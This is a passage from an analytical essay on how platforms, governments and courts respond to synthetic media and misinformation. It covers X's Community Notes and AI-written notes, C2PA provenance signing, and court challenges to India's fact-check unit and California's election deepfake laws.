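X used to share advertising revenue with users whose posts attracted attention. In March 2026, during the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, it said that anyone who posted an AI-made video of armed conflict without disclosing it would lose these payments for 90 days, and permanently after a second violation. 404 Media (2026) points out that X would still let people share such videos. According to Pavithran's *New rules revealed*, X ended the payments in September and replaced them with a programme that has stricter rules on AI. By November X was testing labels that explain why its software flagged a post, which would help creators dispute mistakes (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*).

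YouTube has labelled realistic AI videos since 2024, at first relying on creators to disclose them. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* announced that from May 2026 the company would add labels automatically when its software detected significant photorealistic AI use. Creators can usually reverse a label they think is wrong. The label alone doesn't affect recommendations or payment, but *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that YouTube stopped paying for AI-generated music in December.

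TikTok requires users to label realistic AI content and also uses its own detection software. In November 2025, the company reported 1.3 billion labelled videos (TikTok, 2025), and by July 2026 it had labelled more than three billion items. TikTok also lets users choose how much AI content appears in their feeds.

These rules fit the prediction that more synthetic media lead to more central moderation, since companies increasingly use software to decide what counts as AI-made. But labels and lost payments are mild controls, and the platforms acted partly under legal pressure, since the EU, China and India have all passed labelling rules. Meta's treatment of false claims contradicts the prediction, because the company gave up fact-checking in its largest market more than two years after ChatGPT came out, while synthetic media were spreading quickly.

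### The US government withdraws

The federal government also reduced its role. On 20 January 2025 Trump signed an executive order that forbids federal officials to restrict Americans' speech unconstitutionally. In the order, he accused the Biden administration of using the fight against misinformation as a pretext to press platforms to suppress views it disliked. Within three months, the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence, the federal cybersecurity agency put staff who worked on election disinformation on leave, and the State Department closed its office for countering foreign propaganda.

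Some evidence supported the free-speech argument. Zuckerberg told Congress in August 2024 that White House officials had repeatedly pressed Meta in 2021 to remove posts about COVID-19, including satire. The Supreme Court had dismissed a case about such pressure two months earlier because the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it did not decide whether the pressure was lawful.

The administration then pressured foreign regulators. Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. In December 2025 the State Department restricted US travel by five Europeans who research disinformation or had helped regulate platforms, including the former European commissioner Thierry Breton. Sarah Rogers, an official involved in those restrictions, later praised X's rule on AI war videos as a complement to its notes, which she said reduce the reach of inaccurate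 posts. Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, call this praise hypocritical because the administration had repeatedly attacked measures against disinformation as censorship.

Critics object that the government stopped one form of pressure on speech but kept using others. In March 2025, immigration officers detained Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish student, after she co-wrote an article criticizing her university's response to the war in Gaza. That September, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, Brendan Carr, threatened action against broadcasters over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. ABC suspended Kimmel's show within hours and brought it back the following week. The Department of Homeland Security's subpoenas for the names behind critical accounts are another example.

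None of these actions depended on deepfakes for justification. They support the rival account in one respect, because they show that a government can reject efforts to fight misinformation and still use its powers against critics. The withdrawal also had a drawback that the free-speech argument does not address. The FBI's task force investigated covert foreign operations, which a government can expose without asking anyone to remove an American's post.

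### How Community Notes chooses a note

X's Community Notes began as a pilot in January 2021. Volunteers write short corrections with sources, and other volunteers rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. X uses a "bridging" algorithm, which favours notes that raters who usually disagree with each other both find helpful. With a simple vote count, the larger political camp could approve any note it liked.

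The core of the algorithm predicts each rating as

average rating + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

The system estimates all the values together from the pattern of past ratings, without data on who is on the left or right. According to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), the viewpoint value closely matches political leaning. A note appears publicly if its helpfulness value is high enough.

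Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate two notes. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example sets their viewpoints at −1 and +1, ignores differences in leniency, and includes the average rating in the helpfulness value.

| | Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 76 of 80 (95%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | 79 |
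| Note B | 56 of 80 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 70 |

Note A would win a vote, but the model doesn't take into account that the left-leaning group is four times as large as the other. Note A's helpfulness is the midpoint between the two groups, (0.95 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.55, and its slant is (0.15 − 0.95) / 2 = −0.40. Note B has a helpfulness of 0.70 and no slant, so if the cut-off were 0.60, only note B would appear.

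The real algorithm also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. A separate filter holds back notes whose early support comes mostly from one side, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*.

Bridging measures agreement, not truth. Mündges objects that it gives partisans a veto, so an accurate note on a very popular falsehood can stay hidden because one side rejects it. This is a serious weakness in a polarized country, where the most damaging political lies are often those one side wants to believe. But the veto also makes it hard for a government's supporters to use notes against its critics.

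### Accuracy, speed and coverage

The notes that people see seem to be mostly accurate and useful. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run the system at X's parent company SpaceXAI, cite independent research on this in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). Allen and colleagues judged 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and Chuai and colleagues estimated a 62% reduction in spread.

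Notes reduce reposts less when they appear later. In R Street Institute's data, the median wait for notes that received a verdict was about six hours, not counting the time before someone wrote the note. If half of a post's reposts would have happened before the note appeared, a 46% drop in the rest cuts the total by only 23%. If 80% would have happened by then, the total falls by about 9%.

Between September 2025 and March 2026, X displayed 8.9% of the notes that people wrote. Many of the others attracted too few ratings to appear. In early March 2026, Silverman and Mantzarlis found 11 posts, with over 36 million views in total, that had a visible note about undisclosed or misleading AI images or videos of the Iran war. They found at least 38 more proposed notes about unlabelled AI war content that X was not displaying, on posts with 47 million views. X's rule on payments relied partly on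 notes, so the accounts behind those posts could probably keep earning money.

Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked up posts that the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of those on Instagram had a corrective Community Note, compared with 20.5% on X. Meta replied that its programme was newer and needed time. Users may also correct different claims from those professionals check, so these figures don't show how much falsehood the notes miss overall.

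### When AI writes the notes

In September 2025, X began letting approved AI systems propose notes, which people still rate. The R Street Institute found that X displayed 18.0% of AI-written notes over the next seven months, about twice the rate for human-written notes. However, AI systems could only write notes on posts that users had flagged, and their notes may have been displayed more often partly because those posts attracted more raters.

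For a closer comparison, Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and collected 108,169 ratings of its notes and of human notes on the same posts. Politically central raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was smaller among raters with stronger political views, especially on the right. It was also small or absent for posts about AI-generated content, perhaps because there are few authoritative sources to cite about a new fake.

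Eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception. In June, SpaceXAI's own writer, which uses versions of the company's Grok model, produced 52% of displayed notes, according to Miller and colleagues. On 42% of posts with a visible note, no human had proposed one. Miller and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people were satisfied with the AI note. People may also have given up because the AI had already proposed a note, although R Street Institute found that human output held steady until March.

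Human raters still decide which notes appear, and SpaceXAI's AI writer has to use the same public interface as its competitors. But SpaceXAI trained the writer on what raters previously found helpful, so it learns to write notes that raters will agree are helpful. A mistake that Grok repeats could also reach many more posts than one volunteer's mistake.

The notes still depend on professional reporting. AI writers often cite Reuters, the BBC and fact-checking sites, and 21 of the 49 notes in Silverman and Mantzarlis's sample cited a fact-checking site. If fact-checkers close because platforms no longer pay them, the notes that replaced them will have fewer sources.

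### Signing a file's history

Notes deal with claims, while provenance data deal with where a file came from. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. It works roughly like this:

1. A camera or AI tool creates an image and writes a record, called a manifest, that states which tool made the image and whether it used AI.
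2. The software calculates a hash of the image, a short code that would almost certainly change if anybody altered the image, and puts it in the manifest.
3. The software signs the manifest with a secret key. It attaches a certificate, which a recognized authority has issued to show whose key it is.
4. The manifest travels inside the file. If someone edits the image in compatible software, the software adds and signs a new manifest that refers to the old one.
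5. A platform that receives the file recalculates the hash, checks the signature, and looks up whether the certificate comes from an authority on its trust list.

If all the checks succeed, the platform can tell who signed the record and that nobody has changed the file since, but not whether the picture is misleading. A photographer could use a signing camera to photograph a deepfake on a screen, and the signature would still be valid.

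A signature is extremely hard to forge but easy to remove. A screenshot is a new file with no manifest. Many websites discard embedded data when they compress an image, to save space and to avoid publishing details such as the photographer's location. TikTok acknowledges that labels can disappear when people edit or re-upload a video elsewhere. A file that has lost its manifest looks the same as the billions that never had one.

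An invisible watermark, a pattern hidden in the image or sound, can survive some copying and help a platform recover the lost record. TikTok adds one that only TikTok can read, which makes it harder for others to remove but prevents other platforms from using it.

### What platforms do with the data

Recent tests suggest that platforms often lose or ignore these signals. In 2025 the Washington Post uploaded the same AI video to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was AI-made, and it put the notice where few viewers would look, according to *Platform Transparency Falters*. That October, Indicator published 516 AI-made posts on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them, or 33%.

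Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

Some failures had simple causes. Meta's image generator recorded AI use in a different part of the file from the one C2PA uses. Instagram recognized some of the generator's images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, according to IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything from OpenAI's tools, so the method can work if both the toolmaker and the platform support it.

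These were also easy cases, because the testers used well-known tools and did not try to hide anything, as a deceiver would. Provenance data are therefore more useful for proving a photograph genuine than for catching fakes. They are a possible answer to the liar's dividend, but only if viewers don't treat every unsigned photograph as suspect, because many people who film police violence will be using old phones that don't sign their footage.

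### Who holds the authority

Community Notes lets many users share the decision on whether a particular note appears, so no minister, editor or executive makes it. X also publishes the algorithm and the ratings, which let outsiders discover that eight accounts wrote half the visible notes. But X still controls the rest of the system. It sets the cut-off, decides who may take part, ranks the posts and now writes most of the notes that people see. Meta has as much control but discloses less. It has not said which notes failed to appear or what result would persuade it to keep fact-checkers in Latin America.

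Anyone can use C2PA's standard, but a certificate is little use unless its issuer is on the trust list. A small newspaper or a dissident's camera app could produce an accurate record that platforms treat as unverified. The coalition's steering committee includes Meta and, since July 2026, TikTok (C2PA, 2026). These companies help write the standard and also decide whether their own users see the records made with it.

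None of this is authoritarian control as defined here, because the companies are not rulers and people can publish elsewhere. But concentrated ownership gives a government fewer people to pressure. Zuckerberg could end fact-checking for the whole country with one announcement, and he could restore it or replace it with something stricter just as quickly if a future president made similar threats. Such pressure would be easier to notice, though still possible, if an independent body ran the trust list and every large platform had to publish the kind of data X does.

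## Courts, expiry dates, repeal and protest

When officials press a platform in private, nobody has an order to challenge. If they put the same demand in a law or rule, judges can strike it down, legislators can reject or repeal it, an expiry date can end it, and protesters can pressure the government into dropping it. The last step in the chain, in which control escapes independent review and lasts, happens only if all of these checks fail.

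### India's fact-check unit

In April 2023 India's government amended its internet rules to cover false claims about its own "business". The government would appoint a unit to identify posts on that subject as "fake or false or misleading", and platforms would then have to make reasonable efforts not to host them. A platform that refused could lose its protection from liability for users' posts. The comedian Kunal Kamra and groups representing editors and magazines challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court.

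In January 2024, Justice G. S. Patel of the Bombay High Court considered the rule unconstitutional, while Justice Neela Gokhale would have upheld it. On 20 March the government formally established the fact-checking unit, and the Supreme Court suspended it a day later, according to JURIST's *India Supreme Court halts government fact-checking unit amid free speech concerns* (2024). A third Bombay judge, A. S. Chandurkar, then sided with Patel, and the High Court struck the rule down on 26 September in its final judgment, *Kunal Kamra v Union of India* (2024).

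Chandurkar had explained his reasons six days earlier in a separate opinion, the Bombay High Court's *Kunal Kamra vs Union of India* (2024). The main ones amount to five tests, and the rule failed them all:

- The restriction must serve a permitted purpose. India's constitution lists eight grounds for restricting speech, including state security, public order and defamation. Falsehood is not one of them, and citizens have no "right to the truth" that the state can enforce by restricting speech.
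- The government must not judge its own case. Here it would have ruled on claims about itself, and the chance to sue afterwards was not an adequate safeguard.
- The terms must be clear. The rule did not define "misleading" or say how the unit would recognize it.
- Ministers must stay within the powers that Parliament gave them. They had used a rule to create what amounted to new law.
- The restriction must be proportionate. The rule lacked sufficient safeguards against abuse.

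The government offered to apply the rule only to facts, not to satire or opinion. Chandurkar refused to uphold the rule on that basis because the assurance would not bind later governments.

According to *Judgment Matrix of Kunal Kamra* (Gupta, 2024), Gokhale thought in her dissent that the disputed words had clear ordinary meanings, that platforms could add a disclaimer instead of deleting a post, and that users could still go to court. But she called the challengers' worries about the government's intentions justified. The result depended on one judge's vote, so it is weaker evidence that courts are a reliable check than the list of failed tests suggests.

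A narrower measure could probably survive. Parliament would have to pass it, tie it to one of the eight grounds and define its terms. Someone independent of ministers would have to hear from the author before making each decision, and give reasons for it. The government can also publish its own version of the facts. Its press bureau already had a fact-check unit that does this, and a Delhi High Court (2026) order mentions a clarification the unit published in June 2026.

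The case is still pending. The Free Press Journal's *SC To Examine Centre's Appeal* reports that the Supreme Court excused a 400-day delay in the government's appeal. In March 2026 the court sent the appeal to a three-judge bench but refused to suspend the Bombay ruling in the meantime. The judges also said they would lay down principles for curbing online misinformation, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union’s appeal on IT Rules 2023*. The court may therefore write part of the next rule itself.

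The Bombay ruling kept ministers from running an official arbiter of truth, but they still have the broader power to send platforms takedown notices about any content they consider unlawful. In its challenge to the Sahyog portal, X argued that officials could order removals only under section 69A, which has stronger safeguards (SFLC.in's *Analysis of X Corp v Union of India Judgement*), but the Karnataka High Court dismissed the case. On 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court froze X's appeal and related cases while it considered whether to hear them itself, according to The Tech Trace's *Edition 34*. The government wants the court to hear them alongside the fact-check appeal. The freeze does not stop the takedown notices.

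### California's election deepfake laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws against election deepfakes on 17 September 2024. AB 2839, which took effect immediately, banned "materially deceptive" images, video and audio that were likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election, and let anyone who received such material sue. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove election deepfakes that users reported.

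Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos, sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. Kohls had parodied a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement, using an AI imitation of her voice to call her "the ultimate diversity hire", and Newsom had denounced the video. Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 after 15 days and called it "a hammer instead of a scalpel" (Fortune, 2024).

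Mendez, of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, permanently struck the law down in August 2025 in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). He applied strict scrutiny, the test American courts use for laws that restrict speech because of its content. The state has to show that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would serve that interest.

California met the first half of the test, because Mendez accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and cited the fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire. But the law applied only to fakes that hurt a candidate, not to those that flattered one, so it discriminated by viewpoint. It also let almost anybody sue, even people the fake had not harmed. Satirists could avoid liability only by adding a disclaimer, which would often have filled the screen and, in Mendez's words, would "kill the joke". Many other states also exempt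 deepfakes that carry a disclosure, so a similar objection could succeed there if the required label is large.

Mendez suggested several narrower laws that might be constitutional. California could:

- punish false speech only if it actually causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation;
- ban demonstrably false claims about when, where or how to vote;
- let only candidates sue, and only if unprotected false speech has harmed them.

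The New Hampshire robocall might fall under the first, and a fake announcement that a polling station had closed would fall under the second. Kohls's parody would fall under neither. Requiring an intent to deceive would not be enough to make a broader ban constitutional, because the US Supreme Court has held that the Constitution protects even some deliberate lies. A law like Canada's, which requires an intent to mislead, would therefore be vulnerable in the United States.

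The ruling is less convincing on practical alternatives. California's expert said that deepfakes spread too fast for governments to counter, but Mendez thought the state had not shown that fact-checking and tools such as Community Notes would fail. Notes on X often arrive late or not at all. Existing law may not work either. In 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted the political consultant behind the robocall, although federal regulators had fined him $6 million.

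AB 2655 failed for a different reason. The Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025) reports that Mendez found it conflicted with Section 230, a 1996 federal law that shields platforms from most liability for users' posts. Legal Newsline notes that he did not decide whether the law violated free speech, and that the ruling applied only to X and Rumble. Section 230 limits states, but Congress could pass its own removal law, as it did for intimate images. Whether such a law violated free speech would still be an open question.

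California appealed in September 2025. In March 2026 the challengers defended the Section 230 ruling in a brief and argued that AB 2655 was also unconstitutional.

### A withdrawn bill and a withdrawn decree

A legislature can act before anyone has to go to court. Australia's government introduced a revised misinformation bill in September 2024, after the backlash against its 2023 draft. The bill would have let the communications regulator approve industry codes for platforms and impose its own standards if the codes failed. Platforms could have been fined up to 5% of global turnover.

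The bill was milder than its critics often suggested. It exempted professional news and satire, and generally gave the regulator no power to order the removal of individual posts. The strongest objection was that the bill, like the Take It Down Act, made removal the safe choice for platforms, because they faced large fines for doing too little and none for removing too much. The lower house passed the bill in early November, but the government lacked a Senate majority. The conservative opposition, the Greens and several independents opposed the bill, and ministers abandoned it on 24 November.

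Days later, the same Senate approved the ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which the main opposition party supported. The Senate had blocked the misinformation bill because enough parties disliked that particular measure, not because it objected to new controls in general. A government with a majority in both chambers could have passed both bills.

An executive can reverse itself quickly, as Bolivia's did in 2020. In March the interim president, Jeanine Áñez, made pandemic misinformation a crime by decree, and on 7 May another decree extended the offence to printed and artistic material. A week later, 54 days after the first decree, Áñez repealed the speech provisions after protests from journalists and human rights groups. But the government had already announced in April that it had arrested 67 political actors over disinformation and attempts to destabilize it.

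Áñez repealed the offence by decree, without going through Bolivia's legislature, where her opponents had a majority. She led a weak interim government that had promised elections, so she had reason to avoid a fight with the press. Repeal by decree is fast, but a president who can abolish a crime that way can also bring it back. Malaysia's fake-news offence returned even though parliament had voted to repeal it.

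### Expiry dates

An expiry date changes what happens when nobody acts. Opponents of a permanent law need a majority to repeal it, whereas supporters of a temporary one need a majority to keep it. How much this helps depends on how readily legislators vote for renewal. If each annual vote has a 95% chance of passing, the chance that a power survives ten votes is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

If a power has a 70% chance of surviving each vote, its chance of surviving ten in a row is only about 3%. That figure is correct only if the votes are independent, and a power that has survived several votes is usually more likely to survive the next.

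Britain's experience was close to the first case. In November 1974, days after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. At first, ministers had to ask Parliament to renew it every six months. Parliament kept renewing or replacing the Act for a quarter of a century, until the Terrorism Act 2000 made many of its powers permanent.

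Legislatures can also write temporary powers into ordinary law. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the French parliament extended a state of emergency six times. It ended in November 2017, but by then parliament had put milder versions of several emergency powers into a permanent statute. Similarly, of the 16 Patriot Act provisions that were due to expire at the end of 2005, the US Congress made 14 permanent a few months later.

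One of the other two provisions was the basis for the bulk collection of phone records. Congress renewed it several times while most Americans did not know how the government was using it. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed the programme. The provision was due to expire again in 2015, and this time Congress ended bulk collection. The deadline gave opponents a chance to force a vote, but without the leak they would probably have lost it, as they had before.

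A good expiry clause should require a report on how the law has been used, as well as a vote on renewing it. For a law on synthetic media, an independent body could report how many posts officials removed, how many users appealed and how many won. Renewal could also become harder over time. South Africa's constitution lets a simple majority of the National Assembly extend a state of emergency once, but requires 60% for later extensions. If the law lapses, officials should have to delete the data they collected under it and withdraw any orders still in force.

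Legislators can always argue that the danger from deepfakes continues, so before renewing a power they should have to show that it has helped. Taiwan's deepfake procedure, for example, has not been used, so legislators there would have to explain at its first renewal how it had helped.

### Nepal's platform ban

On 4 September 2025 Nepal's government ordered internet providers to block 26 platforms, including Facebook, YouTube, WhatsApp and X, because they had missed a deadline to register with the communications ministry. TikTok had registered and stayed online. The government said that fake accounts were spreading hate speech and false information. The courts did not stop the block, and the government cited a recent Supreme Court order in favour of compulsory registration.

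Thousands of people, many of them students, marched on parliament in Kathmandu on 8 September. Police opened fire, and 19 people died that day. The government lifted the ban that night, four days after imposing it. Protests grew the next day anyway, and crowds burned parliament, government offices and the Supreme Court. Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. More than 70 people died in the unrest across the country. On 12 September Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, became interim prime minister, with elections set for March 2026.

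The ban explains the timing of the protests better than their scale. It cut off families from relatives working abroad and small businesses from their customers. But young Nepalis had already been sharing videos that contrasted the luxury enjoyed by politicians' children with their own prospects, and many of the protesters' slogans attacked corruption. Restoring access did not calm the country, which suggests that the ban was not the main grievance.

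The killings weaken this inference. By the morning of 9 September people were also furious with the police and the ministers responsible for them, so the second day's unrest cannot be attributed to anger at corruption alone. Most plausibly, corruption had created the anger, the ban brought people onto the streets, and the shootings turned a protest into a revolt. A more trusted government might have imposed the same ban and survived.

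Nepal's government cited misinformation to justify control, and much of the public refused to accept it, which counts against the chain's fourth link. But everyone noticed the ban because it blocked 26 platforms at once. A government that uses AI to hide particular posts is much less likely to provoke mass protests, because most people's feeds look the same as before.

AI also makes protesting riskier. In July 2026, days after tens of thousands of young Indians marched towards Parliament, Delhi police parked a van near the main protest site. As a reporter walked past, a screen inside framed the reporter's face in green and showed an accuracy score, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2026). People who expect the police to identify them later may stay at home, even if marching is allowed.

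### Speed, cost and independence

| Check | Time before it worked | Main cost | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian courts | One day for the suspension, nearly 18 months for the final ruling | Litigation | Judges willing to rule against ministers |
| Court in California | 15 days for AB 2839 | Litigation | Independent judges and strong speech rights |
| Australian Senate | Before the bill became law | Ten weeks of debate | A chamber the government did not control |
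| Bolivian decree | 54 days | Arrests | A weak government under pressure |
| Expiry date of the US phone-records power | Nearly 14 years | Years of secret collection | A leak, and legislators willing to vote no |
| Nepalese protests | Four days | More than 70 deaths | Crowds willing to face gunfire |

Protest relied least on independent institutions but took by far the heaviest toll. Australia's Senate stopped the country's bill before it could restrict anyone, but only because voters had denied the government a Senate majority. Courts acted quickly when judges could suspend a measure before deciding the whole case. Without a suspension, a measure continues to do harm while the judges deliberate. South Korea's real-name rule lasted five years before the Constitutional Court struck it down.

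These checks tend to work best where authoritarian control is least likely. Russia and China do not have courts that would have ruled as Mendez did. Still, a check that often fails can prevent more harm than one that nearly always works, if it operates where the danger is greater. Suppose that a robust democracy has a 5% chance of attempting authoritarian control and its courts would stop 90% of attempts. A fragile democracy has a 60% chance, and its courts would stop 20%. The courts prevent control in

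0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5% of robust democracies and

0.60 × 0.20 = 12% of fragile ones.

With these invented numbers, the fragile group is still far worse off, because attempts succeed in 48% of its countries and only 0.5% of the robust ones. But in this example, a small improvement in the fragile countries' courts would prevent more authoritarian control than perfecting the courts in the robust ones. India belongs somewhere between the two groups. Its judges have stopped one government plan and allowed another, so it matters who the judges are.

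### When the attack is real

The opposite worry is that checks leave a country defenceless during a real attack. If a fake video released on polling day shows an election official saying that voting has moved to the next day, even a 15-day court case would end too late to help. Officials can deny the claim immediately without anyone's permission, but some voters will see only the video.

France has tried to speed up court review. Under a 2018 law, during the three months before a national election, a judge must decide within 48 hours whether to stop the spread of a false claim. The claim must be manifestly false and likely to distort the vote, and its spread must be deliberate, massive, and artificial or automated. In the first case, in 2019, two opposition politicians asked a Paris court to make Twitter remove a misleading tweet by the interior minister about protesters at a hospital. The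 court refused, partly because the tweet exaggerated a real incident and so was not manifestly false. The strict test that protected the minister would also protect his critics.

When even a judge would be too slow, a law could let election officials restrict a post for 48 hours, after which the restriction would lapse unless a judge had confirmed it. Suppose officials restrict 100 lawful posts by mistake. If posts stay down until their authors sue, and only 5% of the authors do, at least 95 of those posts never return. If restrictions lapse automatically, the posts return within two days unless a judge makes the same mistake.

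This arrangement requires a judge for every order officials want to keep, so it suits a few election emergencies but not the routine moderation of millions of posts. A minister could also abuse it by using those 48 hours to hide a genuine recording just before a vote, and the judge's correction would come too late.
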